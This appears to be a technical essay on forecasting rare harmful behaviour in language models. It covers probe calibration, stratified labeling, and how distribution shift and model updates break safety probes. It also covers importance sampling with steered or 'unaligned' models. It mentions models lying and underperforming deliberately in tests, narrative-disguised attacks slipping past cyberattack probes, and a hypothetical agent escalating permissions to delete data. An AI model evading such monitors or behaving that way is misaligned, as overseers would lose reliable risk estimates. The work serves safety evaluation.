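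These underestimates would probably become large overestimates in real traffic. McKenzie and colleagues made half of each test set high-stakes and removed the ambiguous cases. Suppose that texts with an output of 0.3 are high-stakes half the time in such a set. If only 1 in 1,000 texts in real traffic is high-stakes, correcting for that rate lowers the probability to 0.1%, so the raw output is 300 times too high.

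Flagging texts above a threshold has the same problem. The best probe caught 43% of high-stakes texts at a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes ones. About 98% of the flagged texts would be high-stakes in a balanced test set, but only about 4% would be if 1 in 1,000 texts were high-stakes.

McKenzie and colleagues also fine-tuned their probes on labeled examples from the datasets they would be tested on. As few as 32 examples, half of them high-stakes, improved the average AUROC. With more examples, the probes outperformed their best baseline, Llama-3.3-70B prompted to classify the texts. Training on the synthetic data first still helped with 256 examples. But AUROC measures only ranking, so these results don't show whether fine-tuning improved calibration.

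The labels are also a judge's ratings of situations, not records of what a model did. The team found that higher stakes ratings went with more deceptive behavior by Llama-3.3-70B in tests of lying and deliberate underperformance, but found no clear relationship in two other tests. In a test where the model could conceal a possible rule violation from an auditor, it was less deceptive when the stakes were higher. So even a well-calibrated stakes probe would not give a rate of deception.

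Other probes vary widely in calibration. A common measure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to recognize correct medical answers and found that the raw outputs were severely miscalibrated. They note that an error below 0.05 generally counts as good calibration.

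Probes can be well calibrated. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.010 or less on four kinds of text. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a probe that estimates whether a model's forecasts are correct, with a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the confidence the model stated in words. However, these figures come from tasks in which both outcomes are common.

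### Why a small average error is not enough

To calculate the expected calibration error, an evaluator sorts cases into bins by predicted probability. *Socrates Loss* (2026) gives the formula

ECE = Σ (n_m/n) · |observed_m − predicted_m|

where n_m is the number of cases in bin m and n is the total. Because of the weight n_m/n, a bin with very few cases hardly affects the result.

Suppose 100 of a million queries have a predicted probability of 0.9, but only 10 of those lead to the behavior. All other queries have a predicted probability of 0, and none lead to the behavior. The forecast rate is 90 in a million, nine times the true rate of 10 in a million, but the calibration error is only 0.0001 × 0.8 = 0.00008.

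The expected calibration error limits how far a forecast rate can be from the observed rate on the same data, because errors in opposite directions can only cancel. An expected calibration error of 0.005 guarantees a forecast within 0.005 of the observed rate, but for a behavior that occurs once in 100,000 queries, that margin is 500 times the rate itself. An evaluator could get a much smaller calibration error by predicting 0 for every query, since the error would then equal the behavior rate. *TCE* (2023) makes this criticism of calibration measures in general: when events are rare, a small value may reflect their rarity rather than good calibration.

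An average calibration error can also hide large differences between groups. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis, found that a 32-billion-parameter model had a calibration error of 0.42 for the less rare diseases and 0.73 for the rarest. Reporting the worst bin instead of the average would highlight such failures, but *Socrates Loss* rejects this measure because a bin with few cases can have a large gap by chance.

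Weather forecasters face a similar problem with extreme rainfall. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) shows that a forecast can pass the standard calibration checks and still be wrong about extremes. A proper scoring rule is an accuracy measure that gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the true distribution. The paper cites a proof that no such rule can reliably detect a wrong tail, because a forecast with the wrong tail can score almost as well as the true distribution.

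Allen and colleagues instead run two checks above a high threshold. The occurrence check tests whether outcomes exceed the threshold as often as predicted, and the severity check tests whether the outcomes that exceed it are distributed as predicted. A forecast can pass one check and fail the other. In one of their examples, a forecaster draws the scale of each forecast at random from the correct distribution, independently of the actual scale that day. The predicted number of exceedances is right on average, but the forecasts badly underestimate how extreme the exceedances are.

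Their method covers outcomes measured on a numerical scale, so both checks apply directly to forecasts of probe margins. A yes-or-no behavior has no severity in this sense, but an evaluator can adapt the occurrence check. For all queries with a score above t, it compares the number that led to the behavior with the sum of their predicted probabilities:

ratio(t) = (behaviors observed above t) / (sum of predicted g above t)

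In the example of 100 high-scoring queries, the ratio is 10/90, or 0.11, so we can see the error that was hidden in the average. Repeating the calculation at increasing thresholds would show whether g levels off or falls. The ratio's precision still depends on the number of behaviors observed. With 10, its relative standard error is about 30%.

Developers can also train for tail calibration. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) adds a penalty for miscalibrated tails to the training loss. A probe developer would need labeled examples in the tail to calculate this penalty.

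### Labeling more of the high scores

Scoring queries takes much less effort than labeling them, so an evaluator can score a large sample and then choose where to spend the labels. In stratified labeling, the evaluator divides the queries into groups by score, labels a random sample from each group and weights the results by group size. If group h contains a share W_h of all queries and a fraction p_h of its labeled sample led to the behavior, then

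estimated rate = Σ W_h · p_h

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this method for estimating how much of a platform's content breaks its rules. Using a poor classifier to define the groups makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the labels alone determine each p_h. The same is true of a probe. The method also doesn't need a formula for g.

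The table shows an invented example with 100 million scored queries and 10,000 labels. To label a query, the evaluator samples one reply and grades it. For a fixed number of replies, sampling one reply to each of many queries gives a better estimate of a group's rate than sampling many replies to a few queries.

| Group by score | Labels | Behaviors found | Contribution to the rate | 95% upper bound |
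|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.01% | 1,000 | 50 | 5 in a million | 6 in a million |
| Next 0.99% | 4,000 | 4 | 10 in a million | 23 in a million |
| Lowest 99% | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 590 in a million |

The estimated rate is 15 in a million. A random sample of 10,000 queries would most likely have found no behaviors, but the stratified sample found 54, enough to measure the risk at high scores. These positives also help to estimate g. King and Zeng note that logistic regression remains valid when the sampling depends only on the explanatory variable, which here is the score. The evaluator can therefore use these labels in a Platt fit without weights, as long as the straight-line assumption holds, but still needs the weights to calculate the rate.

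The last row shows the limit of the method. The evaluator found no instances of the behavior among 5,000 queries from the lowest-scoring group, but that group could still add up to 590 in a million to the overall rate, about 40 times the estimate for all groups combined. A random sample of 10,000 queries with no instances would have given a tighter upper bound on the overall rate, 300 in a million. Reducing the lowest group's bound to 10 in a million would take about 300,000 labels from that group, almost as many as the evaluator would need without a probe.

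Grading errors also matter most in the lowest group. A grader that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless replies would add about one false case to the 50 cases in the top group. It would add about five in the lowest group, which the weighting would turn into a false behavior rate of about 1 in 1,000.

*Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) studies how to divide a fixed number of labels among groups. Variance is smallest when each group's number of labels is proportional to W_h·√(p_h(1 − p_h)), where W_h is the group's share of the population and p_h is its unknown behavior rate. If the rate in the lowest-scoring group were 1 in a million, the formula would assign that group about three quarters of the labels, even though it would account for only about a fifteenth of the behavior.

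Suppose that a type of disguised request makes up 1 in 100,000 queries, leads to the behavior half the time and always gets a low score. It adds 5 in a million to the true rate. About 97% of the time, the 5,000 labels from the lowest group would include no positives from these requests, so the estimate would omit their contribution. Otherwise, a single positive label would add about 200 in a million, which is 40 times too much. The estimate would be correct on average over many repetitions, but a developer labels only one sample before a release, and that sample will most likely miss these cases.

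## Distribution shift in the tail

Labels cover only the queries and the model that the evaluator tested. A forecast of the behavior rate combines the score distribution, f(s), with the calibration curve, g(s), and both can change after the test.

A change in the mix of queries alters f. If more people use a model for security research, a cyberattack probe will assign high margins to more queries, even if the model responds to each query as before. A change in the relation between score and behavior alters g. For example, attackers may discover a phrasing that makes the model more likely to comply without affecting the probe's margin. A model update can alter both, because the new model may produce different activations and respond differently to the same query.

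A new mix of queries can also change g, because g(s) is an average over all queries with score s. Suppose half of the queries with a score of 5 are crime fiction that the model always handles safely, and the other half are real requests that lead to the behavior 20% of the time. Then g(5) is 10%. If the fiction disappears, g(5) doubles to 20%, even though the model hasn't changed. g is guaranteed to stay the same when the mix changes only if all queries with the same score have the same risk.

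### How a small shift multiplies rare scores

Suppose scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One query in a million then scores above 4.75. If the mean rises by 0.5, about 10 in a million score above that threshold, and if it rises by 1, 87 in a million do. The table gives the factor by which the number of queries above the threshold increases, for thresholds of different rarity. The exponential distribution in the table also has a standard deviation of 1.

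| Original rarity | Normal, mean +0.5 | Normal, mean +1 | Exponential, mean +1 | Normal, spread +10% | Exponential, spread +10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.4 | 9.2 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.4 | 33 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10.5 | 87 | 2.7 | 7.8 | 3.5 |

With an exponential tail of rate λ, adding δ to every score multiplies the exceedance rate by exp(λδ), whatever the threshold. As the threshold rises, this factor grows for a normal distribution, whose tail gets steeper, and shrinks toward 1 for a heavy-tailed one. A forecaster who is unsure of the tail's shape is therefore unsure how much a shift would change the exceedance rate. The last column shows that even with an exponential tail, the error is the same at every threshold only if the shift is uniform. If the scores also spread out, the error grows further into the tail.

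Real shifts rarely change all scores equally. Suppose that 1 query in 1,000 now comes from a new group whose normally distributed scores average 3 instead of 0. The number of queries scoring above 4.75 rises about 40-fold, but a developer who monitored only the mean score would not notice, because it rises by only 0.003.

### Why the tail is a shift of its own

Developers usually train probes on ordinary queries and deliberately constructed attacks, often only a few thousand in total. Even if nothing changes after the test, the highest-scoring query in a million may resemble none of these examples.

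*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) shows how much a probe's measured performance depends on the harmless examples in the test. Tsatsos trained probes for four base models on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe questions contain the same alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. He then tested the probes on toxic prompts from OR-Bench. AUROC was between 0.944 and 0.998 when the harmless examples were ordinary instructions, but fell to between 0.669 and 0.840 when they were benign prompts that sound harmful.

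At their default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of the ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of the harmful-sounding ones. The results for harmful-sounding instructions are a better guide to how the probes behave in the tail.

### From curated prompts to real users

Evaluators often set a threshold on curated prompts, then apply it to traffic that looks different. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, trained a linear probe to detect jailbreaks on 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. They set its threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a collection of curated instructions. With Llama-2-7B, the same threshold flagged 19.8% of harmless prompts from real users in the ToxicChat dataset. Another detector, which compares a prompt's activations with those of stored examples, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of these prompts across four models.

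Distribution shift can raise or lower the share of responses above a threshold. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reports results for a probe with a threshold set at the 90th percentile of its responses to text from the Pile, a large training corpus. About 10% of responses to new Pile text exceeded the threshold, as intended, compared with 3.8% for answers containing many numbers and 12.7% for chat instructions. If responses were normally distributed with equal spread on all three kinds of text, chat instructions would exceed a one-in-a-million threshold set on Pile text about 26 times as often as the answers containing many numbers.

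### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Prompt length can change both the scores and which queries rank highest. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. They used 3,175 examples, mostly short single prompts. For the tests on long prompts, they embedded harmful and harmless requests in code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points, kept the one that performed best on validation data, and set its threshold without using any long prompts.

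| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Rolling attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

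Averaging margins across tokens fails because the harmless text dilutes the harmful request. If a 500-token request with an average margin of 4 sits in 900,000 tokens with an average margin of −2, it raises the overall average by about 0.003. An attention probe learns to weight some tokens more heavily, but it still spreads its weights over the whole prompt.

Taking a maximum avoids the dilution, but a long prompt has many more chances to produce a high score by accident. The MultiMax probe adds up the highest token score from each of several learned scoring functions, called heads. It caught every long attack but also flagged most of the harmless long prompts, compared with 1.1% of the harmless short ones. If long prompts went from 1% to 10% of harmless traffic, the share of that traffic flagged would rise from about 1.9% to 9.2%, even though the traffic would be no more dangerous.

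The rolling attention probe takes a weighted average within each 10-token window and uses the highest result. It performed almost as well as the attention probe trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train. This is good evidence that a better way of combining tokens can handle a change in length. But it doesn't solve the problem of disguised requests, since the same probe missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a narrative.

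Kramár and colleagues found that the attention probe performed about as well as any other design on public datasets where training and test examples came from the same distribution, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the probe's weakness. Their test of long harmless traffic contains only 812 prompts, which is too few to measure how often the rolling probe produces scores as rare as one in a million.

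### Changes in wording and source

In their medical study, Mishra and colleagues separated several kinds of change that other tests combine. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite 500 exam questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's words, a clinician's shorthand and casual internet language. They trained probes in four models, each with 2 to 8 billion parameters, to recognize correct answers in the textbook versions.

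On held-out textbook questions, the average AUROC was 0.775. It fell by an average of 0.095 in the other three styles, with the largest drop for clinical shorthand. Testing on medical specialties left out of training lowered it by only 0.031, but testing on other exam collections lowered it by 0.12 for MMLU-medical and 0.21 for MedMCQA. Rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions in the format of the original exam made no difference. The team suspects that the way MedMCQA's wrong answers were written caused the drop, but did not test this directly.

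The scale of the scores changed much more than their ranking. For Llama-3-8B, the threshold that best separated correct from incorrect answers was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patients' wording, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for casual language. The table gives the expected calibration error before and after fitting a calibration curve.

| Style | Raw | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
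|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Casual | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
| Average | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

Platt scaling helped most, probably because isotonic regression overfitted the small calibration sets. The remaining error of 0.135 is hard to interpret because, with about 100 test statements in ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated score would have a measured error of around 0.1 by chance. The raw errors are too large to be due to chance alone.

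Training on all four styles recovered an average of 0.061 AUROC on the three non-textbook styles. Broader training data can therefore reduce the effect of a shift the developer anticipates.

### When the developer updates the model

A probe can rank prompts about as well after a substantial change to the model as before it. Tsatsos applied each probe, without retraining, to two successors of its base model, one fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 (distillation) and one trained to follow instructions. On XSTest, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°. A probe measures movement only along its own direction, so rotation into other directions may not affect it.

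The scores were less stable. On the distilled models, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of the benign but harmful-sounding prompts, up from 29% to 42% on the base models. Thresholds also failed to transfer between datasets. A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of toxic OR-Bench prompts.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model without changing the probe or the threshold. Their 18 main tests covered 16 public model updates. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests. In the other nine, it at least doubled in two and fell by half or more in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in each of these cases.

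If scores are normally distributed and that largest increase, a factor of 15 at the 1% threshold, came from a uniform shift, the shift would be about 1.3 standard deviations. The same shift would make scores above the one-in-a-million threshold about 270 times as common.

Shire and Kim found that the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores after the update accounted for most of the change in the rate. A model using only those two numbers matched it to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases, including 17 of the 22 in which the rate had clearly moved. A forecaster might use the same numbers to shift and stretch a fitted tail after an update. This might work at the 1% level, but both numbers summarize ordinary scores, so a forecaster can't tell from them whether the shape of the far tail has changed.

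### Why the same ranking can give a different rate

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if an update adds 1 to every margin. But the number of queries above a high threshold may rise 87-fold. If the old curve g has a slope of 1 in log-odds, it now overestimates each query's odds by a factor of 2.7. The forecast therefore rises even if the model is no more dangerous than before.

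The opposite can also happen. Goel and colleagues' fine-tuning made attacks far more successful but did not affect a probe that reads the original model, so only g changed.

A slight loss of ranking quality can matter in the tail. Suppose harmful and harmless queries have normally distributed scores with equal spread and means 3 standard deviations apart. A threshold exceeded by 1 in 10,000 harmless queries catches 24% of harmful ones. If an update reduces the separation by 13%, as a 30° rotation would in a simple model, AUROC falls only from 0.983 to 0.967, but the share of harmful queries above the same threshold falls from 24% to 13%.

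*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) shows the gap between ranking risk and estimating failure rates, using actual failures as labels. OpenVLA controls a robot from camera images, and blocking part of the image reduced its success rate from 57% to 17%. A probe trained on the blocked images identified the steps just before a failure with an AUROC of 0.972, although the training and test runs used the same tasks and starting positions. When Mahato and Ren shifted the images instead of blocking them, AUROC fell to 0.689. With a threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on unaltered images, the probe still issued an average of 3.3 separate warnings per unaltered run.

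### Whether output probabilities are safer

The elicitation probability avoids some of these problems because it measures the current model's behavior. After an update, an evaluator can recompute it for the same queries to see how the risk has changed, without refitting a calibration curve. However, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge, extrapolating it to a larger deployment still assumes a stable distribution of queries. If users begin to send a more dangerous kind of query, the old tail will underestimate the risk whether its scores came from activations or outputs.

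Many other output-based scores are, like a probe's margin, only proxies for the behavior. Mishra and colleagues compared their probes with the probability that a model assigns to "yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. Across the three non-textbook styles, AUROC fell by an average of 0.063 for that probability and 0.095 for the probes. Averaged over all four styles, the probes still had a higher AUROC on the two smaller models and about the same AUROC on the larger ones. The probes also did better than two other output scores, one based on next-token uncertainty and the other on agreement between repeated answers.

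Other results are also mixed. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a frozen probe for errors in keeping track of information within a prompt. The probe outperformed the model's own confidence on all six models under each of three shifts, including new vocabulary and new distracting text. *SpecGuard* (2026) detects hidden triggers with an output-based score, the rate at which a model accepts tokens proposed by a draft model. On clean prompts, the average rate ranged from about 0.68 for news summaries to 0.83 for math problems, so a threshold set on one task could be badly wrong on another. The evidence therefore supports using the elicitation probability where an evaluator can measure it, but gives no general reason to prefer output-based scores.

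### Recalibrating on recent traffic

A forecaster can update the distribution of scores without labels by scoring recent queries and fitting the tail again. If only the model has changed, stored queries are enough. Shire and Kim rescored their stored harmless prompts after each update and reset the threshold, which brought the share flagged back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target on average. According to a concurrent study they describe, this method restores the intended rate only when the stored prompts come from the same population as the prompts used to validate the threshold, so it can't correct for a change in users.

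Shire and Kim compared ways to decide when to recalibrate. A rule based on changes in AUROC caught only 2% of the cases where the share flagged had doubled or halved. Estimating the new share from the mean and spread of stored harmless scores caught 92% of them and raised false alarms in 10% of the other cases. A general test for any change in the score distribution caught more, but raised false alarms in nearly half of the other cases.

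The new sample must contain enough high scores. Tehabsim and colleagues set their original thresholds using 200 curated prompts, so a threshold meant to flag 1% depends on about two of them. With 1,000 recent prompts, it would depend on about ten, which still leaves a relative error of roughly 30%. Recalibrating on real-user prompts brought false alarms closer to the target, but it also showed that detectors mostly missed some types of attack at the new threshold, despite a high AUROC.

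Updating g requires new labels, especially at high scores. For example, detecting an increase from 5% to 10% in the behavior rate of the top-scoring group, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, takes about 430 labels from each period. Unlabeled scores can't replace these labels. Shire and Kim cite a result that no correction based only on unlabeled scores can be calibrated for every possible update.

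Unlabeled traffic could reveal a new behavior rate if the scores of dangerous queries and of harmless queries each kept their old distribution, and only the proportion of dangerous queries changed. If a threshold catches a fraction T of dangerous queries and F of harmless ones, and flags a fraction A of all traffic, the proportion of dangerous queries is

(A − F)/(T − F)

For rare behaviors, this calculation is very sensitive to F. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 queries is dangerous, T is 50%, and the evaluator believes F is 1.00% when it is actually 1.01%. The formula then gives about 21 dangerous queries in 100,000 instead of 1.

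Recalibration also requires recent traffic from the model itself, and there is none before release. A developer can use conversations from the previous model, but users may behave differently with the new one.

### Reweighting old tests

If a developer can predict how the mix of queries will change, old labeled tests may still be useful. Importance sampling can adapt them to the new mix by weighting each query by p_new(x)/p_old(x), if the weights are accurate and the model's response to each query stays the same.

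Suppose a test of 10,000 queries includes 10 long prompts, and the developer expects long prompts to make up 10% of future traffic. Each long prompt gets a weight of 100, and each of the others a weight of about 0.9. A common measure of the resulting loss of precision is the effective sample size:

(Σw)²/Σw²

The effective sample size here is about 925, so reweighting discards more than 90% of the test's precision. The estimate for long prompts, which make up a tenth of future traffic, also depends on only ten test prompts. If the original test had contained no long prompts, reweighting could not correct for their absence, and the developer would have to collect some.

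Reweighting by score is easier than reweighting by type of query, because the developer can measure the old and new score distributions directly. But it assumes that g is unchanged. In the crime-fiction example, reweighting by score would account for how common a score of 5 had become, but it would still use the old risk of 10% for that score instead of the new 20%.

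## Using internal signals to choose samples

A forecaster who estimates the behavior rate from a score needs a calibration curve, which is least reliable at the highest scores. An evaluator can avoid relying on this curve by using the score only to choose which queries or replies to sample more often. A grader then checks what the model wrote, and the evaluator uses known weights to correct for the oversampling.

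Importance sampling makes this possible because it weights each failure by p/q, and the score affects only q. A worse score changes q, but the weights change to match, so the estimate is still correct on average over many repetitions. By contrast, a calibration curve that is ten times too high makes the forecast ten times too high, no matter how many queries the evaluator scores.

Stratified labeling uses a probe this way to choose queries. The evaluator can apply the same idea to replies to a single query by sampling from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often. To weight a reply, the evaluator divides each token's probability under the original model by its probability under the altered one, then multiplies these ratios together. Small differences compound, so if every ratio is 1.1, a 100-token reply has a weight of about 14,000.

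### How a guide can mislead

Suppose a model gives two kinds of harmful reply to one query. It answers directly in 2 of every million replies and gives a warning before answering in 8 of every million, so the true probability of harm is 10 in a million. An evaluator draws 1,000 replies from the original model or from one of three altered versions. Harmful replies of the same kind all have the same weight.

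| Sampled model | Direct answers expected | Answers after a warning expected | Relative standard error | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.002 | 0.008 | 1,000% | 0 |
| Balanced | 100 | 400 | 3% | 10 in a million |
| Lopsided | 40 | 10 | 25% | about 10 in a million |
| Narrow | 500 | 0.01 | 800% | 2 in a million |

The lopsided version is a poor source of samples, because only 5% of its replies are harmful and most of those are the less important kind. Even so, an equally precise estimate from the original model would take about 1.6 million replies.

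The narrow version produces more harmful replies than the lopsided one but gives a much worse estimate. About 99% of the time, the sample contains no answer with a warning, and the estimate is about a fifth of the true value. In the other 1% of cases, a single such answer usually raises the estimate to about 800 in a million. The low estimate will also look precise, because the sample contains about 500 harmful replies with identical weights, which makes the standard error appear to be about 3%.

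In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang and colleagues separate these two sources of error. If a fraction r of the N sampled replies is harmful on average, the squared relative error is

(1/N) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

The first term is large when harmful replies are still rare in the sample. The second depends on χ², which measures how much the mix of harmful replies differs from the original model's. χ² is the sum of p²/q over all kinds of harmful reply, minus 1, where p is a kind's share of the original model's harmful replies and q is its share of the altered model's. The terms in brackets are 19 and 45 for the lopsided version, and 1 and about 64,000 for the narrow version.

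An evaluator can limit the error by drawing a tenth of the sample from the original model and calculating the weights for the combined sample. The error is then at most about as large as in an ordinary test with a tenth as many replies. This is weak protection for rare events, since an ordinary test of 100 replies would almost certainly find none.

### Steering the model toward rare replies

Angell and colleagues (April 2026; also at ICML) build the altered model with activation steering. They find the difference between the original model's average activations on two contrasting sets of examples, then shift its activations along that difference while it writes. This makes the behavior more common without any training.

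Stronger steering produces more harmful replies, but they are less like the original model's harmful replies, which makes the weights more uneven. The team therefore tunes the strength and two other settings. One controls how much the steered model's token probabilities are blended with the original's. The other is the number of tokens after which the original model takes over the reply, and from that point every factor in the weight is 1. The team uses a tenth of the queries to pick the settings under which the original model's harmful replies are most likely.

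Blending at each token gives every possible reply some chance of appearing, but the weights can still be large. If the original model contributes 10% of each token's probability, each token can multiply the weight by up to 10, so a 20-token reply could in principle have a weight of 10²⁰. Drawing 10% of complete replies from the original model instead would cap every weight at 10.

The main test used the 313 harmful questions and five models from the team's repeated-sampling experiment. For most questions, estimates from 1,000 steered replies were close to those from 10,000 ordinary ones. Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 replies are enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, an ordinary sample of 500 would contain a harmful reply only about 5% of the time.

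However, the comparison is weakest at these low probabilities. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that none of 10,000 ordinary replies will be harmful, and the team excluded questions with no harmful replies from the comparison. If exactly one reply is harmful, the 95% interval for the true probability runs from about 3 in a million to 6 in 10,000. The test therefore can't confirm much smaller estimates, such as the 5 in a trillion for one question put to Phi-4. An estimate that low could also occur because the steered model rarely produces the harmful replies that the original model is most likely to give.

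There is further evidence that the method can identify risky wordings. For each of 100 questions, the team took the paraphrase with the highest estimated risk and drew 100 ordinary replies. The share of questions with at least one harmful reply rose from 11% with the original wordings to 61% with these paraphrases for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

The team also estimated how often two models flattered the user or invented facts, using 20 leading questions for each behavior. Steered sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. The advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behavior.

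Angell and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges make mistakes, which the sample weights can magnify, as in stratified labeling. If the judge wrongly flags one ordinary refusal with a weight of 1 in a sample of 1,000, that adds 1 in 1,000 to the estimate, which is ten times the true probability if the behavior occurs once in 10,000 responses. The method also requires access to the model's parameters and examples for building the steering direction, and such examples may not exist for a behavior nobody has seen.

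### A guide that does not define the event

Yang and colleagues' method, iterative unalignment, doesn't need examples of the event. A yes-or-no check defines the event, and a separate surrogate score guides training toward changes in the model's weights that are likely to make the event more common. The surrogate doesn't have to estimate the event's probability.

Suppose the event is an agent gaining elevated permissions and then issuing a destructive delete command. The surrogate could reward any delete command. In many of the resulting outputs, the agent wouldn't have elevated permissions, so the check would count them as zero. This wastes samples but doesn't bias the estimate. A surrogate that favored only one way of deleting data would be more dangerous, because the altered model might almost never use the other ways. The surrogate should therefore cover as much of the event as possible,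 even if it also rewards many harmless outputs.

Training repeatedly samples outputs from the altered model and updates it to raise the surrogate score, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty increases when the samples' weights become too uneven, as measured by the effective sample size. Yang and colleagues warn that this measure can't show that the altered model covers the whole event, since outputs that are never sampled don't affect the measure. The narrow version in the example above would pass such a check among its harmful replies. After training, the evaluator draws new outputs and calculates the estimate with exact weights.

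In the main test, each event was the appearance of a chosen token somewhere in an output. Because these events were so simple, the team could get much better reference values than Angell and colleagues had. For each ordinary output, they added up the probabilities the model gave the token at each step until it first appeared. This sum provides information even when the token never appears. With about a million outputs, the standard error was about 1% for the rarest tokens.

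For 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small and tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, about 1,100 samples were enough to get within a factor of ten of the true value 95% of the time. Direct sampling would have needed about 92 million. Including training, the method used roughly 950 times less computation than direct sampling.

Training takes more computation than it saves when events are more common. For three words appearing in a set order, direct sampling took less computation at a probability of 1 in 10,000, while iterative unalignment was slightly better at 1 in 33,000. The larger Gemma model also needed about four times as many samples as GPT-2 for single tokens of similar rarity in 10-token outputs.

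These results provide little evidence about activation-based surrogates, because the surrogate for the single-token events was the average log-probability of the target token. A probe margin could be used instead, but training might then change the probed activations without changing the model's output. In that case, the importance weights would still be exact, but the event would remain rare.

Yang and colleagues ran one preliminary test of an imperfect surrogate. They trained a model to produce the word "connect" and used it to estimate the probabilities of five events. The error was smallest when the event was the word "connect" appearing. It was larger when other words could also satisfy the event, and when the event required other words in addition to "connect".

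### Rewriting replies

An evaluator can also guide sampling without altering the model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts transition path sampling, a method from statistical physics. The researchers start with one reply to a fixed prompt, cut it at a random point and have the model write a new ending. They then accept or reject the new reply according to its score. With a bias toward high scores of strength 1, for example, they always accept a higher-scoring reply of the same length, and accept one that scores 2 points lower about 14% of the time. They repeat this at several strengths and combine the samples to recover the model's original probabilities.

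The experiments use an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The scores are a reply's reading difficulty and its log-probability. A probe could provide the score that guides sampling, because that score can differ from the quantity of interest, but these experiments use the same score for both.

The rewriting method depends on its chain of rewritten replies reaching every important kind of rare output. Yang and colleagues tested this with five tokens, using their own surrogate to guide the chain. For a token with a probability of about 1 in 90,000, the rewriting method and iterative unalignment gave nearly the same estimate, about a third too low. For three rarer tokens, the rewriting method never produced the event, so its estimates were 0, while iterative unalignment came within 36% of the true values. The rewriting method had about 38% more computation, by Yang and colleagues'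 accounting. However, they used the same settings for every token, so better tuning might have helped.

### Following a trend between two models

Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe version of the model but, as in ALE, they extrapolate along a straight line instead of reweighting. Their post, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, uses Qwen 3 4B and a variant whose tendency to refuse has been largely disabled. At each token, they blend the logits of the two models:

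α · (original logits) + (1 − α) · (variant logits)

The blended model is the variant at α = 0 and the original model at α = 1. The method measures how often the blended model complies with a harmful request at several values of α, then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate, using only rates below 50%. Extending the line to α = 1 gives the estimate for the original model.

Suppose the blended model complies 30% of the time at α = 0.4 and 3% at α = 0.55. The rate falls by a factor of ten for every 0.15 increase in α, so extending this trend to α = 1 predicts a rate of 3 in 100,000. If the second measurement were 2%, the prediction would be about 6 in a million. With 100 replies at each point, one reply separates 3% from 2%, so it would change the prediction fivefold. Actual fits often use more than two points, which reduces the noise. More samples eventually correct an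 importance-sampling estimate, but they can't correct this extrapolation if the true trend curves.

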